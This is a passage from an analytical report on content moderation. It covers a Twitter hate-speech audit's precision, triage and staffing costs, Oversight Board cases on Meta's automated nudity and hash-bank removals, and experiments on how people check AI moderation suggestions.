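One reason is that hate speech is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table applies these rates, invented for illustration, to a million posts in every row and shows what happens as hate speech becomes rarer.

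| Hateful posts per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 2,900 | 2,320 | 19,942 | 10% |

The last row uses the audit's figure of 0.29%. The classifier is no worse than in the first row, but about nine out of ten of its flags are now mistakes, because 2% of 997,100 harmless posts is far more than 80% of 2,900 hateful ones. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 3,900. English-language Twitter carried about 51 million tweets that day, so wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones would have led to about a million wrongful removals.

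Results from research datasets can be misleading if hate speech is much more common in them than on a real platform. The models in *HateDay* had an average precision of 87% on specially written test cases and 40% on existing academic datasets, but only 9% on a representative sample of tweets. The academic datasets also contained too little of the political hate that was common on Twitter.

Among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate, 38% were false alarms that were offensive but had no protected target. Such tweets often use the same swear words as hate speech and are much more common. Other false alarms came from people quoting hate speech, such as a tweet asking whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some replies were impossible to judge without the conversation. One said only that illegal migrants "say it themselves", without indicating what they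 said.

Even very explicit wording did not reliably indicate violent hate. To check whether Twitter had been deleting extreme tweets within the first ten minutes, the researchers searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that called for killing or exterminating a protected group. They read the 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate, so a filter that automatically removed every match would have been wrong 85 times. Many of those 85 were presumably quotations or condemnations.

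### How a poor classifier can still rank well

The classifiers were too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own, but they were good at ranking hateful tweets near the top of a list. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 32,000 would contain about 1,450 of them. If all 32,000 were removed automatically, more than 95% of the removed tweets would be innocent. But a reviewer who checked those 32,000 would find nearly 16 times as many hateful tweets as one who checked 32,000 at random, who would find only about 93.

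Ranking hateful tweets above most others is much easier than finding a threshold above which most tweets are hateful, as classification requires, because most tweets are about things like football or breakfast and contain nothing resembling hate speech. An angry but permitted tweet that scores above a hateful one lowers precision but moves the hateful tweet only one place down the list.

Ranking alone still leaves reviewers with a lot of work. In *HateDay*, reviewing the top-ranked 1% of tweets caught between 20% and 40% of hate speech in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% caught between 70% and 90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, the top 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

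Tonneau and colleagues reduced the workload in the 2026 audit by aiming to prevent exposure to hate speech instead of finding every hateful tweet. Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all early engagement with hateful tweets. The researchers therefore simulated a triage system in which reviewers worked down a list of tweets, ranked by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus early engagement. The logarithm kept a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest.

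In the simulation, each reviewer judged 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three reviewers judged every tweet. Each reviewer therefore added capacity for about 267 tweets a day. The researchers then calculated what share of the engagement with hateful tweets involved tweets that reviewers would have reached.

A tweet with no early engagement goes to the bottom of the queue however hateful it is, so a threat that only its target has read might never reach a reviewer. The simulation also counted engagement as prevented even though it had happened before the system could rank the tweet, using it as a stand-in for later engagement, which the data did not include. If engagement in the first ten minutes is a poor predictor of how far a tweet will spread, real reviewers would prevent less exposure than the simulated ones.

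### What reviewers could prevent and what they would cost

The earliest staffing figures by language come from X's autumn 2023 report to the European Commission. According to Daily Dot, X had 2,294 moderators for the European Union, including 81 who mainly spoke German, 52 French and 20 Spanish. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that 31% of this workforce handled hate speech, based on hate speech's share of manual decisions in a later X report. That leaves about 25 German speakers, who could review roughly 6,700 tweets a day. The six Spanish speakers could review about 1,700, although there were nearly ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German.

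With this staffing, triage would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech on average across the six languages with figures. It would have made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter probably had more reviewers in September 2022, before Musk's job cuts, so it could have done somewhat better.

The imbalance also appeared in X's actual staffing. According to The Media Leader, a study of moderation staffing found that X had 9% as many moderators per post for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and Spanish. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 listed only 1,275 moderators, of whom 15 mainly spoke Spanish and five Portuguese.

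The researchers then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for living costs elsewhere, down to $4.53 for Arabic, based on Egypt. The table compares the annual cost with the highest fines under Britain's Online Safety Act, the EU's Digital Services Act and Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the EU law has since largely replaced. Cost percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, and fine percentages are shares of a company's global turnover.

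| Content | Goal | Annual cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Prevent 80% of exposure | 1.3% | 10% (UK) |
| German | Prevent 80% of exposure | $21 million | About $52.5 million (Germany) |
| French and German | Prevent 80% of exposure | 0.8% | 6% (EU) |
| All eight languages | Prevent 80% of exposure | 7.9% | 10% (UK), 6% (EU) |
| All eight languages | Review 80% of hateful tweets | 16.6% | 10% (UK), 6% (EU) |

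Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages with three reviewers per tweet would take 21,665 full-time positions, each staffed every day of the year. With one reviewer per tweet, it would take 7,222 positions and cost 2.6% of revenue. These estimates cover only wages, so training, management and psychological support would raise the cost.

A maximum fine is also a poor measure of what a company expects to pay. If money were the only consideration, spending 1.3% of revenue each year to avoid a fine of 10% of revenue would make sense only if the chance of that fine was above 13% a year. For German tweets, the chance would have to be about 40%. Fines under the German law included €2 million for Facebook and about €5 million for Telegram, both for procedural failures. Each was much less than the estimated cost of moderating German tweets for a year.

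The first fine under the Digital Services Act was larger, at €120 million, but it concerned X's transparency and blue checkmarks, not hate speech. X has asked a European court to annul it, and the US government has applied to support the challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The cost comparison shows that large platforms could probably afford much more review, but not that the law gives them enough reason to pay for it.

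### Whether money is really the limit

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of "resource allocation, not technical limits". Their evidence supports this fairly well for English, French and German, where a modest share of revenue would pay for a large reduction in exposure. It is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, which account for much of the total cost because the classifiers rank their tweets so badly. English made up about half of the tweets in the eight languages but only about a sixth of the cost, even though its reviewers had the highest wage. A better Arabic classifier would reduce the number of reviewers needed, so technical limits are still part of the problem for Arabic.

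The conclusion also depends on the simulation's assumption that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see and never remove an innocent one. The audit's own annotators were much less consistent. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. They agreed easily on the many harmless tweets but often disagreed about the rest. In one breakdown of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had called 103 hateful, two had called 151 hateful, and only one had called the remaining 169 hateful. Those 169 must have got their final label from a later discussion or from the first author's check.

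If paid reviewers voted as these annotators did, majority vote would remove only 254 of the 423, or 60%. The 80% reduction in exposure would then shrink to about 48%, and the 24.5% reduction under reported staffing to about 15%. These estimates are rough, because hate speech that spreads widely may be easier to recognise, and someone working through a queue of suspicious tweets may be more alert than someone reading random ones.

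Reviewers can also remove tweets wrongly. The top 32,000 tweets in the earlier example include about 30,550 that are not hateful. If a single reviewer misjudged 5% of those, about 1,500 would be wrongly removed, slightly more than the number of hateful tweets in the whole batch. Three reviewers deciding by majority would cut this to about 220 if their mistakes were independent. The real number would probably be higher, because a sarcastic or quoted remark may well mislead all three.

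X's own figures suggest that reviewers do make many mistakes of this kind. When users appealed decisions to limit the visibility of English posts for hateful conduct, X reversed 45% of the manual decisions and 57% of the automated ones. Users appealed only 2% to 3% of these decisions, probably the more doubtful ones, so the overall error rates may be much lower. Reviewers and software may also have handled different kinds of posts. Still, the figures do not support treating every reviewer's decision as correct.

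The annotators and the models saw only the text of each tweet. A reviewer who could also see the conversation and the author's profile might resolve many of the disagreements, and a model might do better with the same information. The audit cannot show how much this context would help, because the people who labeled the tweets had none. It also had no way to flag tweets with split votes for closer attention, as some panel-based designs do.

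GPT-5.1 was also at a disadvantage because its instructions defined hate speech to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators applied Twitter's narrower rule about direct attacks and incitement. Some of its false alarms may have been correct under the definition it was given. The model is also about a year old, and Meta reports that its newer models make fewer errors than its reviewers. A current model with the right policy and the whole conversation would probably do considerably better. Automatic removal would still require it to make very few mistakes on harmless posts, and a better model cannot settle cases where people disagree about the right answer. Better models would also improve the ranking, which would reduce the work of human triage.

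The data are four years old, and X has changed a lot since then. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes how Musk loosened the moderation policy after buying the company. *A Platform Problem* (Cohen, 2025) reports on a study of English-language posts that found a 50% rise in hate speech between January 2022 and June 2023. The audit's estimates of prevalence and cost may therefore be too low for X today. The difference between classifying and ranking should last longer, because it depends mainly on hate speech being rare.

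More recently, X has begun sending Ofcom, Britain's regulator, quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that it had received the first one. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, Ofcom found that X was reviewing this content faster but was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal posts.

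## Two Oversight Board cases on automated removal and copied human error

The Twitter audit counted the tweets that had disappeared, but it could not trace how the company had reached any single decision. The Oversight Board's cases show how Meta reached particular decisions, because the company answers the Board's questions about what went wrong. The Board's members come from outside Meta and hear appeals from users who have exhausted the company's own process. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta has committed to fund the Board through 2028. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, but its wider recommendations do not, and Meta promises only to answer each one publicly within 60 days, as Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* explains.

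### A nudity classifier and a cancer-awareness post

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, an international breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms, each with a short description, and five of them showed uncovered nipples. Meta, then called Facebook, banned uncovered female nipples except in health-related images, and its rules listed breast cancer awareness as an example. A classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the post anyway.

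The user appealed to Meta, but a person may never have seen the appeal. The company had fewer reviewers than usual because of the pandemic and had said that not every appeal would get human review. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, decided in January 2021, first describes a human review after the Board selected the case on 1 December. Meta then recognised the mistake and restored the post, about a month after Pink October had ended.

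Meta asked the Board to drop the case, since both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. The Board refused, because dropping it would let Meta avoid outside review of any mistake by correcting it at the last moment. Meta also argued that the Board should consider the outcome, not whether a person or a program had produced it. That is reasonable from the point of view of the user, who lost the post either way, but preventing the next mistake requires knowing how this one happened.

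The removal notice cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, which did not mention breast cancer awareness, so it did not show the user that an exception existed. Meta also did not tell users when software had made a decision. The Board asked Meta to tell them, to name the specific rule behind each removal, and to let users appeal to a person when software removed a post for nudity. It also asked Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals, which would uncover mistakes that nobody appealed. The Board accepted that software may have to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent immediately, but it wanted Meta to do this under the policies written for those harms rather than by enforcing the general nudity rule too broadly.

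The Board and Meta disagreed about why the classifier had failed. According to the Board, the software did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* disputes this, saying that the model took text into account but could not allow everything that mentioned breast cancer, because people were adding the phrase to forbidden images to get past the filter. Awareness posts were also much rarer than nudity that broke the rules, so the model had few examples to learn from.

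If Meta was right, better text recognition would not have been enough. A person can usually tell a chart of symptoms from pornography with a misleading label, so the words are a better reason to send a post to a reviewer than to leave it up. Meta ended up with something similar when it deployed better detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that this sent 2,500 more posts to reviewers in 30 days of early 2023. Some of those posts will have broken the rules, but the software would previously have removed them all without review.

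Meta also added the exception to Instagram's guidelines but was less willing to guarantee human review of appeals. In February 2021 it said that reviewers already handled most appeals and that it typically automated removals only when software was at least as accurate as reviewers. A classifier can meet that standard while getting a rare exception wrong most of the time. Meta eventually declined the recommendation, as the Oversight Board noted in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), which overturned the removal of another post about breast cancer. EU law has since given users there a right to appeal.

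### How one decision removed many copies of a cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia commented on another person's post with a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating and kicking someone on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. By then it had been viewed three times and no user had reported it.

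The comment had matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, Meta's name for a collection of hashes that its software compares with posts. Each automatic removal repeats an earlier decision about the same image. Meta's answers in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) show how the process works:

1. A reviewer comes across an image that seems to break a rule and identifies it as suitable for a bank.
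2. For banks under the dangerous organisations policy, two reviewers must agree before the image goes in.
3. Software turns the image into a hash and stores it in a bank for one policy or part of a policy. The cartoon went into a bank for criminal organisations.
4. Meta chooses what happens when the software finds a match. It can delete the post, cover it with a warning screen or, if the bank holds innocent images, leave it alone.
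5. The software checks new uploads against the bank and can also search posts that are already on the platform. If Meta has chosen deletion, every matching post comes down without anyone looking at it.

The search of older posts would explain why Meta removed a comment that nobody had noticed for 16 months. The two-reviewer rule is harder to reconcile with Meta's statement to the Board that "a human reviewer" had added the cartoon by mistake. Either two people misjudged the same drawing or the rule did not work as Meta described it.

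### Why 210 successful appeals did not correct the bank

The bank removed other copies of the cartoon too, and 215 users appealed. Reviewers decided in favour of 210 (98%). But each decision restored only one copy, and because the hash stayed in the bank, other copies could still be removed.

The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team around the time the Colombian comment was removed. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the cartoon or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing or removing it. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on the accounts that had posted them.

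The user who brought the case had lost their appeal to Meta, which upheld the removal but changed the reason, deciding that the cartoon broke its policy on violence and incitement instead. This was presumably one of the five appeals that failed, and it led to the cartoon's removal from the bank, which the 210 successful appeals had not done. Users can go to the Board only if they still disagree with Meta at the end of its own process, so the 210 users who won had nothing left to appeal. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

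Meta went through a long process to verify the total number of removals for the Board but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If users appealed as rarely as YouTube's uploaders did in 2020, the 215 appeals would imply about 7,500 removals, although the appeal rate for this cartoon could have been very different.

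### What feedback from appeals would have changed

A successful appeal against a matched image is evidence that the image may not belong in the bank, as well as that the post was wrongly removed. Under a hypothetical rule, Meta would have paused any banked image if at least eight of its first ten appeals succeeded. The table shows how likely this rule would be to pause an image, assuming that appeal outcomes are independent.

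| Underlying success rate of appeals | Chance of a pause after ten appeals |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost zero |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 98% | 99.9% |

The rule would almost certainly have paused the cartoon after ten appeals. It would hardly ever pause an image that belonged in the bank. Supporters of a banned group could not trigger the rule by appealing in large numbers unless reviewers agreed with them.

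How many removals the pause would have prevented depends on when they happened. If the software removed copies one at a time as people posted them, the pause would have spared most later users. If it found most of them in a single search of old posts, those removals came before the first appeal, and Meta would also have had to restore every copy automatically. Meta was able to do that once the Board took the case, so the main obstacle was that nobody had acted on the alert, not a technical limit.

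An image with a high rate of successful appeals may still belong in the bank. If it breaks the rules in some posts but not in others, as terrorist footage can, Meta could keep the hash but send matching posts to a reviewer instead of deleting them. Appeals also provide little evidence about an image with only a few copies, so Meta would still need to audit its banks.

The Brazilian post probably needed only one attentive person, at the first decision or on appeal. People reviewed the cartoon both when it was banked and on appeal, and the appeal reviewers were nearly always right. Adding more reviewers for appeals would not have helped users who never appealed. A decision to bank an image needs much more care than a decision about one post, because software may repeat it thousands of times. The Board suggested more staff, training and time for the reviewers who make these decisions. The same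 care would be needed if a language model chose the images.

The cartoon also complicates the Board's earlier request that Meta tell users when it has used automation. Meta had replied in 2021 that many decisions involve both people and software, such as when a reviewer acts on one post and software then removes identical copies. Meta removed the cartoon this way. If it had told the Colombian user that a person made the decision, that would have been true of the banked image, but no one had looked at the user's comment before Meta removed it.

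### What Meta has done about its banks

The Board made three recommendations in the cartoon case, and Meta agreed to carry out two in part. The first was to recheck banked images that attract many successful appeals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" much like the rule above. It pauses a group of matching content after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Meta expected that more teams running its banks would adopt it, but each team has its own procedures. For some established banks, staff were already identifying images with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

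Meta also puts images that reviewers have cleared into "ignore" banks, which prevent its software from removing them again, so matching can spread a correct decision as widely as a mistaken one.

The second recommendation was to limit how long a wrongly banked image stays in place after an alert. Meta marked this as complete in its report on the second half of 2025. When a banked image produces an unusually large number of matches, Meta now pauses enforcement while people review it. If they do not finish within a target time, enforcement stops permanently. This procedure would have stopped the removals of the cartoon in 2022, when it stayed banned because nobody responded to an alert.

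The new procedure also has weaknesses. It depends on the number of matches, so a wrongly banked image with few copies might never trigger it. Dangerous material can also spread quickly, as the Christchurch video did. Meta's public description includes no exception for such emergencies, although the full guidance, which Meta shared with the Board in confidence, may contain one. The Board had also asked for a year of data on whether Meta was meeting its target, but Meta's update covers only the guidance.

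Meta rejected the third recommendation, to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. It argued that such figures would confuse people, because matching is one part of a larger system in which a later step may correct an earlier mistake. But in the cartoon case, the later step corrected the mistake only for users who had appealed. The overall precision figures that Meta has published since 2025 are no substitute, because even 7,500 wrongful removals would be about 0.02% of the 36.5 million false positives estimated for Facebook in one quarter of 2025.

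According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board by the end of 2025. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. Exploring a recommendation may not lead to implementing it, since Meta assessed the feasibility of human appeals before it declined them.

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, from June 2025, showed that the Board was still worried about large-scale mistakes. It covered symbols that hate groups use but that can have other meanings, and called for an automatic warning when Meta removes many innocent posts containing them. Meta replied that it would keep using its existing alerts for banks, and at the end of the year it was still assessing the recommendation. It was also still considering an older request to give priority in human review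 to appeals that rely on an exception to the rules, as the Brazilian user's appeal could have done.

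## An experiment on people checking AI suggestions

In both Oversight Board cases, a person who looked at the post could have caught the software's mistake. Platforms often have a person check, but that does not guarantee a better decision. Two reviewers looked at the image that Meta's systems had flagged in the Argentine poem, and both judged that it broke the rules. A single case cannot show how much the flag influenced them, but researchers can measure the influence of such advice in experiments by giving different people the same post with correct advice, wrong advice or none.

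### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

In verification review, a person only confirms or rejects the software's suggestion, which often comes with a short rationale. The check improves the result only when the reviewer rejects a wrong suggestion. Accepting a correct suggestion changes nothing, and rejecting a correct one adds a mistake.

Automation bias makes the useful rejections rarer. Reviewers may go along with a mistaken suggestion (wrong acceptance) or miss a problem because the software did not flag it (omission). A platform can make omission unavoidable by showing reviewers only what the software flagged. If one of the poem's hidden images had broken the rules, even a careful reviewer would have missed it.

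The obvious reason people accept wrong suggestions is that they trust the software too much. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that they may also want to avoid responsibility for a decision. If the decision turns out badly, a reviewer who agreed with the software can point to it, while one who overruled it may have to answer for the mistake alone.

Some remedies help people judge how reliable the software is by explaining its output or showing how certain it is. Others push people to weigh the evidence themselves. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed one of this second kind, evaluative AI, in 2023. Most decision aids give one answer and explain why it is right, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes as "recommend and defend". An evaluative system sets out evidence for and against several answers and leaves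 the choice to the person.

### The same mistake shown in two ways

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared the two approaches on a task close to moderation, reporting illegal posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a way to report such posts, and Facebook's form for Germany lists more than twenty provisions of German law. The researchers built a similar form, recruited 489 people in Germany through an online research panel and randomly assigned them to three groups. After exclusions, 450 participants remained, 150 in each group.

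Every participant went through a feed of twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal. The two illegal posts were versions of the same offence, either displaying a banned symbol, inciting a crime, inciting hatred or selling drugs. To report a post, participants chose a legal provision, marked which elements of the offence were present, gave evidence from the text and recommended an action such as removal or a warning.

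One group did this without help. Another saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both assisted groups, the AI output was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

The researchers planted the errors, so both groups saw the same wrong provision in any given case. The single-suggestion form highlighted it and gave reasons for applying it. The balanced form presented it as one possibility among several, but was not fully balanced when the AI was wrong. It gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the alternatives, some of which had only minimal or placeholder text.

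### Plausible mistakes did the most damage

The table shows how often each group chose the correct provision. Sekwenz and colleagues report the overall percentages but give the differences between types of error as odds ratios. The last three rows are estimates calculated from those ratios, and they add up to approximately the reported totals.

| AI output | Example for a post inciting hatred | Single suggestion | Balanced arguments |
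|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incitement to hatred | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong, all types | | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Wrong, near miss | Incitement to crime | About 23% | About 76% |
| Wrong, too broad | Defamation of religion | About 44% | About 78% |
| Wrong, out of scope | Forgery of data | About 75% | About 70% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 41 percentage points lower than when it was right for people shown the single suggestion, but only 8 points lower for people shown the balanced arguments. The 28-point gap between the groups when the AI was wrong is much too large to be due to chance. The 4.7-point gap when it was right is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the two designs are equally good in that case.

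Near misses did the most damage because their rationales sounded right. One of the test posts called refugees an infestation and demanded that people get them out. A reader could easily take that as a call to commit crimes, so a rationale for "incitement to crime" would seem to fit. Rejecting it requires knowing roughly how German law separates incitement to crime from incitement to hatred, which few people without legal training know. They could easily reject a suggestion that the post involved forging data, because it clearly has nothing to do with that.

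The balanced arguments helped most with near misses because they showed the correct provision to people who might not have thought of it. They had little room to help with out-of-scope suggestions, which were plainly irrelevant. Sekwenz and colleagues describe an advantage for all three types of error, but their coefficients imply that it almost disappeared for out-of-scope suggestions.

This suggests that better models may not make checking easier. A better model will probably stop making absurd mistakes before it stops making subtle ones. Reviewers would then see fewer wrong suggestions, but a larger share of them would be hard to spot.

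### The error rate at which the designs break even

The single suggestion did slightly better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the choice between the designs depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be that error rate, written as a fraction. The expected accuracy is then:

- single suggestion: 86.7 − 40.7*e*
- balanced arguments: 82.0 − 8.0*e*

The two are equal when 4.7 = 32.7*e*, which gives an error rate of about 14%, or one wrong suggestion in seven.

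| AI error rate | Single suggestion | Balanced arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| 10% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| 14.3% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 20% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 79.6% |

The 14% break-even rate is a rough estimate. Sampling error in the 4.7-point gap alone would allow a rate anywhere from zero to about 30%. The estimate also depends on the experiment's mix of errors, about a third of each type. The break-even rate would fall to about 8% if all the errors were near misses, and if all of them were out of scope, the single suggestion might be the better design at any error rate.

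The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way at every error rate. In the experiment, half of the AI output on illegal posts was wrong, and each participant saw only two such posts. A reviewer who has accepted 200 good suggestions in a row may be less alert to a bad one. That could hurt both designs, and this experiment can't show which it would hurt more.

Finally, the calculation leaves out time. When the AI was right, the median decision took 3 minutes 24 seconds with the single suggestion and 3 minutes 56 seconds with the balanced arguments. If those times also held when the AI was wrong, reviewers would make more correct decisions per hour with the single suggestion until nearly half of the suggestions were wrong. They would also make more incorrect ones, but a platform that pays by the hour has a reason to prefer the single suggestion. The 32 seconds that the balanced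 arguments added when the AI was right is almost as long as the 36 seconds that the simulated reviewers in the Twitter audit had for each tweet.

Meta's overall precision of about 91% on Facebook suggests an error rate below one in seven. But that is an average, and socially sensitive decisions are probably wrong more often. The break-even rate is therefore more useful for choosing a design for each type of content than for choosing one for the whole platform. A single suggestion may be fine for drug sales, where the AI is rarely wrong, but a poor choice for reclaimed slurs.

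Sekwenz and colleagues similarly suggest showing balanced arguments only when the model's confidence is low or the user's choice conflicts with its suggestion. Low confidence is an unreliable trigger for socially sensitive posts, since a model can misjudge a reclaimed slur with high confidence. A conflict with the user's choice might work better, provided people choose before they see the AI's suggestion.

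### Choosing a provision is not the same as moderating

Both target posts were illegal, and the main measure was whether participants picked the right provision, but reviewers more often have to decide whether a post breaks any rule at all. The study could not measure how often AI advice leads people to report innocent posts, because the researchers excluded participants who reported any of the ten harmless ones. It also did not test how people respond when the AI overlooks an illegal post, because the planted errors were always wrong provisions.

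The participants were also members of the public with no special training. Reviewers who know the rules might resist a plausible but wrong suggestion more often, though one study suggests otherwise. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared recommendations with an evaluative design in a web experiment with 290 people. Accuracy was the same in both, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a judgement, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

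A change like that can matter a great deal in moderation even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 posts that break a rule and 100 that do not. The first misses 20 violations and removes 20 innocent posts, while the second misses 10 violations and removes 30 innocent posts. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second wrongly removes 50% more posts.

The most important missing number is the accuracy of people who had no help, without which nobody can tell whether either design is better than leaving people alone. Sekwenz and colleagues compare accuracy only between the two assisted groups and use the unaided group to assess written reasons. If unaided participants had been right 70% of the time, the single suggestion would have helped as long as the AI was wrong less than about 41% of the time, and the balanced arguments would have helped at any error rate. If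 they had been right 80% of the time, the single suggestion would have helped only at AI error rates below about 16%, and the balanced arguments only below about 25%.

Neither form of assistance improved the reasons people gave for their reports. Trained coders rated how well each explanation covered the elements of the offence, how sound and how deep its reasoning was, and its overall quality, and none of these ratings differed reliably between the three groups. People given balanced arguments chose better provisions but did not justify them better. This limits how much the design can contribute to accountability, which requires someone to give reasons for a decision. The form made everyone mark legal elements and supply evidence, which may have improved the explanations in all three groups and hidden some of the benefit of assistance.

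The balanced arguments did not reduce what the study calls over-removal. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of the balanced group recommended a severe action such as removal or suspension, compared with 81.5% of the single-suggestion group. The difference is not statistically significant. These responses also may not have been excessive, because the posts were illegal and removing them would often be reasonable.

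Some of the AI's suggestions were out of scope, meaning irrelevant to the post, although the posts themselves fell within the law. None of the 50 people with balanced arguments and only 2 of the 44 with a single suggestion chose the option that would have marked the case as out of scope. Most of those who didn't choose it seem to have found the right provision, but they were still counted as having misrouted the report. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the result to a limitation of the measurement or the interface. This leaves open whether people can recognise cases outside a platform's rules.

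### When a human check lowers accuracy

The results can also be compared with a system that accepts every AI suggestion automatically. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, that system is right 90% of the time. By the calculation above, people checking the same suggestions would be right about 83% of the time with a single suggestion and 81% with balanced arguments. Human checking would be more accurate than automatic acceptance only if the AI was wrong more than about 20% of the time with balanced arguments, or 22% with a single suggestion. The single suggestion would not be the most accurate of the three methods at any error rate. Trained reviewers would presumably overrule fewer correct suggestions than these participants did, which would make checking worthwhile at lower error rates.

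Earlier research had found this pattern in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do.

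The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. Both used the same interface and participant pool, and an AI with the same accuracy.

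| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 1,000 bird pictures, the AI would be wrong about 270 times, so people must have corrected at least 170 of those mistakes to reach 90% accuracy. In 1,000 hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 40 of the AI's correct answers to bring accuracy down to 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding who is right when they disagree with the AI.

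For moderation, this means a human check is most useful when the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as how people in a particular town use a word. A platform can easily lose that advantage by withholding context from reviewers, as Meta did with the Argentine poem.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some of the rest.

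Both analyses give some support to having people and software do separate parts of a task instead. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. In those, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few results this could be chance. In the 2026 analysis, which had more studies, dividing the work was associated with better performance relative to both people alone and the better of the two alone. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers say it needs controlled tests. Conditional delegation is one way to divide moderation work like this.

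Besides accuracy, the law may require human review, and a platform may want someone to be accountable for a decision. But if a reviewer accepts most of the AI's mistakes and overturns some of its correct suggestions, the platform has someone accountable for the decision without much of the judgement that person was supposed to provide.

### Reviewers have biases of their own

Comparisons between people and AI often assume that independent human judgement is sound. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption for disputes in which one side has more power than the other. They used disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, where a customer posts a complaint, the business replies, and other users vote on who is more reasonable.

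The researchers took 100 real disputes, half of which the voters had decided for the customer and half for the business. They then made altered versions, each with one of ten kinds of change that might sway a reader without affecting the facts. For example, one side might cite platform rules, threaten the other, offer compensation, use technical language, pad its statement with irrelevant detail or include a link that led nowhere.

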